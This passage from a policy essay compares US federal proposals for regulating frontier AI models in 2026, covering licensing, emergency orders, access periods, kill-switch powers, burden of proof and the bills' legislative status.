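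Even then, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. Outside evaluators registered with Commerce would review developers and report any such risk within 72 hours. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, developers could pay the evaluators directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the results.

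This puts the burden of persuasion on the government more firmly than the FRONTIER Act does. The Secretary would have to convince an outsider before the order took effect, whereas under the Act the developer would have to obey first and sue later. There is a precedent in antitrust enforcement, where the Federal Trade Commission normally needs a federal judge to block a merger. That precedent also suggests that the requirement need not keep the government from acting quickly, since judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours when officials have their evidence ready. The harder problem is that a judge with no technical background would have to weigh the government's tests against those of a company that knows the model far better.

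Requiring a prior order from a judge would make the law easier to defend under the First Amendment. The administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. That gives the company a fair reason to want a check on officials, but also an obvious interest in the requirement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

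### Access, precautions and shutdowns

Other lawmakers have focused more on giving the government access to models than on what it must prove. Senator Mark Warner (D-Virginia) introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061, in July. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency their model weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The bill text from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) defines a frontier model by its performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, including performance that someone could bring out by modifying the model. That could cover a dangerous model trained with little compute, but a developer might not know whether its model was covered until after testing it.

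Warner later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with Senators Brian Schatz (D-Hawaii) and Andy Kim (D-New Jersey), as PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reported. The bill would give an AI Safety Board 45 days of access to a model before release, slightly less than the seven weeks for which a typical leading model keeps its lead. Its supporters failed to get it through the Senate in September. An access period alone doesn't require anyone to prove anything. It gives officials time to test a model and, if they find a danger, to warn people or use another law. If the Board could also withhold consent, the period would become a license with a deadline.

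Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) were meanwhile negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they were considering letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof of those precautions. The government could also block certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Of the 2026 proposals, this comes closest to the framework, because a developer would have to justify its own conduct. But it would do so only when asked, and could presumably release its model in the meantime. As of mid-September, no text was public, and Stan described the main fight as over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted on a role for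 government experts.

In October Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. On the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. In a lawsuit, the injured person bears the burden of persuasion, and only after the injury. Cantwell's authorship may matter more than any single term in her framework, because she is in line to chair the committee that received the Romney group's bill.

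Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes required safety plans, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties, and an emergency power over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. That sounds like a burden of proof on the developer, but the announcement doesn't mention approval before release.

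The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would intervene later still. Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced it on July 23. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders, while the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began inside a test of an unreleased model.

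### The answers side by side

| Design | If the government does nothing | Who supplies the evidence | What officials must find or receive | Who decides | What the power reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (2024) | No release | The developer | Sufficient safeguards against four listed risks | The oversight entity | Release; notice only for training |
| Bill (2024) | Release | The developer, using the government's test | An insufficiently mitigated listed risk | The Under Secretary, with an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce | Release |
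| FRONTIER Act | Release | The developer, plus licensed assessors for the largest companies | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce, then possibly a court | Training, internal use and release |
| Anthropic's draft | Release | The developer and registered evaluators | A near-term risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Release and use |
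| Access periods in Warner's two bills | Release after 21 or 45 days | The developer, by giving access | Access to the model | The developer, once the period ends | Release |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Probably release | The developer, on request | Reasonable precautions, or an unsafe model | The government, with a challenge in court | Release |
| SAFE AI outline | Probably release | The developer, with outside checks | A serious and immediate danger | The federal government | Release, and possibly earlier stages |
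| AI Kill Switch Act | The system keeps running | The operator, by reporting incidents | A serious incident | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | Systems offered to outsiders |

Only the framework clearly keeps a model off the market if the regulator does not act. The FRONTIER Act allows the most intervention inside a company, since orders under it can halt training or internal use, which neither of the 2024 texts allows.

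### A model that is moderately good at hacking

The differences matter most for a model that is harmful but not catastrophic. Suppose a company with $8 billion in revenue and $20 billion in AI spending over three years trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. In tests, 100 amateurs with ordinary hacking tools break into 18 practice networks, and another 100 who also have the model break into 30. Professionals do no better with it. The testers expect more small attacks on shops and clinics, but they can't describe a plausible attack that would kill dozens of people or cost $1 billion.

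Under the framework, the company would have to convince the licensing body that its filters were good enough. If officials had doubts, they could license the model for limited public use, with the most dangerous functions switched off, or for vetted security firms. This seems about right for such a model, though the company might wait a long time for a decision.

Under the 2024 bill, the Under Secretary could cite the 12 extra successful break-ins per 100 attempts and find the cyber risk insufficiently mitigated, even if the harm weren't imminent. But the bill gives no power to set conditions, so a cautious official would probably allow the release. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would require the company to submit to federal tests, but a poor result wouldn't block the release.

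Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would publish its test results and release the model. Its assessor might recommend better filters, and the company would have to answer within 14 days, but the Secretary couldn't issue an emergency order because the likely harm is too small. The definition counts only damage from a single incident, so many small attacks never add up:

1,000 break-ins × $2 million each = $2 billion

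That is twice the Act's threshold for damage, yet none of the 1,000 incidents would come close to it.

The Act also makes emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the President, can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It doesn't bar officials from using other laws on other grounds. Oddly, Commerce could apparently still try export controls on this model, as it did with Mythos, but would have to follow the Act's procedure for a far more dangerous one.

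Anthropic's draft would give Commerce no reason to go to court over this model, and the SAFE AI emergency power probably wouldn't apply either. The Senate negotiators' bill might not cover it, since Cruz said the talks concerned biological or nuclear threats. The Kill Switch Act would apply only after an attack serious enough to count as an incident.

Warner's July bill might help more than any of these. Given 21 days and the model's weights, the National Security Agency could learn which software flaws the model finds and tell software makers to fix them. A patch protects people from anyone trying to exploit the flaw, including attackers using another company's model.

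So only the two 2024 designs would clearly let officials hold this model back. That is acceptable for most such models, provided the filters stay on. It is much worse if the company later publishes the weights, because anyone could then remove the safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would require the company to publish a new report for that release, but not to get permission.

### Why developers might carry the burden

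The first reason is that developers have the evidence. They know what went into the training data, which tests they ran and which failures they saw. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could search the training records of its research model, while officials had to write letters asking for a briefing. This gap may become harder for outsiders to close. In the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, of an institute that favors mandatory audits, said that it is becoming more difficult to understand why models do what they do.

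One counterargument is that a duty to supply evidence would be enough. The government can require test results and records while still bearing the burden of persuasion, as it does under the 2024 bill. The FRONTIER Act goes further by letting assessors see unredacted records and requiring them to report any limits on their access.

But the burden of persuasion also affects what evidence gets produced. A developer has a reason to pay for better tests if doubt counts against it, but if doubt favors it, a thorough test can only hurt its chances. A compromise would leave the burden on the government but treat inadequate testing as a ground for delay. None of the 2026 proposals clearly does this.

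The other reason is that some harms can't be undone. Published weights are one example, and deaths are another. Even a small chance of disaster can therefore justify waiting. Suppose a delay costs a company and its customers $500 million, and a disaster would cost $20 billion. On average, waiting is worthwhile if

probability of disaster × $20 billion > $500 million

which is true whenever the probability exceeds 2.5 percent. A government that had to show that disaster was more likely than not would let a model with a 10 percent risk through, though the expected loss would be $2 billion, four times the cost of the delay.

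The reply is that the same arithmetic favors release for most models. If the probability is one in a thousand, the expected loss is only $20 million, and a rule that delays every model costs far more than it saves. The calculation also leaves out a model's possible benefits, such as finding software flaws for defenders. The numbers are also guesses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, but his estimate covers the whole technology and doesn't help in judging a particular release.

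This favors a short hold on models that do badly on a first test over a license for every model. The case for putting the burden of proof on the developer is strongest when it wants to publish the weights of a model that did badly, because that release is permanent.

### Why developers might not

A developer can prove that its tests found no danger, but not that no danger exists. Suppose testers try 1,000 times to get a banned answer out of a model and fail every time. By a standard rule of thumb, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If users then make 100,000 similar attempts, the test result is consistent with as many as 300 successes:

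100,000 × 0.003 = 300

Real attackers may do better, since they share tricks that the testers never thought of.

Many dangers have no agreed test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the most important requirements in OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for federal rules, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. If a license depended on such methods, officials would have to refuse everyone or approve companies on trust.

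That is a serious problem for the framework, but also for the alternatives. The FRONTIER Act's assessors would need the same missing methods, and a Secretary who had to show an imminent catastrophic risk would struggle without them. Poor tests don't settle who should bear the burden of proof, but they make the choice matter more because more cases end in doubt. A license also doesn't have to require proof of perfect safety. The FDA approves drugs with known side effects after weighing them against the benefits, and officials could ask whether a developer had passed the best tests available.

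The second objection is that requiring permission favors established companies. Getting a license is a fixed cost, which a large company can spread over more sales. If an application required $20 million in tests and legal fees, that would be 0.25 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $8 billion a year and 10 percent for one that takes in $200 million. Large companies could also hire former regulators and help write the standards. A rival with a better product might wait months for a decision from officials who had dealt with the large companies for years.

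The compute threshold weakens this objection, because any company that can afford a run of 10^26 operations is already well funded. Size tiers weaken it further, but the FRONTIER Act's tiers are badly drawn, because a developer counts as large only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. A company that had spent $12 billion on research and sold nothing would escape the safety plan, the annual audit and the assessor, whatever its model could do. It would still have to report on each release and could still receive an emergency order. The framework that Anthropic published in June avoids this problem, because a developer of very large models would meet its size requirement with either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual research spending above $1 billion.

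Some critics would rather not have officials judge models at all. *Be It Enacted*, a proposal published on the technology policy blog Hyperdimensional in October 2025, would require large developers to disclose how they manage safety and leave harms to the courts. Disclosure requires little of developers and would give outsiders something to check. But a lawsuit is a poor remedy for a catastrophe, since the victims may be dead and the damages may exceed the company's assets.

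Even the FRONTIER Act's milder duties have met resistance. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, said the auditing in the June draft on which the Act is based could put trade secrets at risk. The Act answers much of this complaint by letting developers set security rules for assessors and redact public reports, but the assessor would still give spies another place to steal a company's secrets.

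### Where the bills stand

After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers from January, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, as the Romney group's bill did two years earlier.

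| Proposal | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In committee in the House; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Safety Board bill | Failed to pass the Senate in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In the House Homeland Security Committee; Lieu wants a vote before January |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated privately; not introduced |
| Cantwell's framework | Not a bill |
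| SAFE AI Act | An outline; the sponsors are still seeking comments |

The FRONTIER Act has the most complete text, but that text may change. The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and part of it to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Trahan is now reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican partner. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

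The largest dispute is over state law. The July text would bar states from imposing new risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting duties on developers. Its definition of auditing includes approval as a condition of release, so no state could set up a license like the one in the 2024 framework. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but a net loss because it displaced so much state law. Trahan's proposal, as summarized in November, would keep stricter state laws, and Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

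*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill was the only one with a chance before 2027. In January, Thune will lose control of the Senate's schedule and Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee, so any later deal would depend more on Cantwell.

The new majorities are too small to pass a law over the President's objection. Ending a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. The Associated Press reported that some skeptical Republicans might help, but that Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a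 law firm's forecast, likewise found bipartisan interest in AI safety rules but called the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Given the votes required, a bill to license every large model has little chance of becoming law. An emergency power, which already has Republican sponsors in the House, has a better chance.
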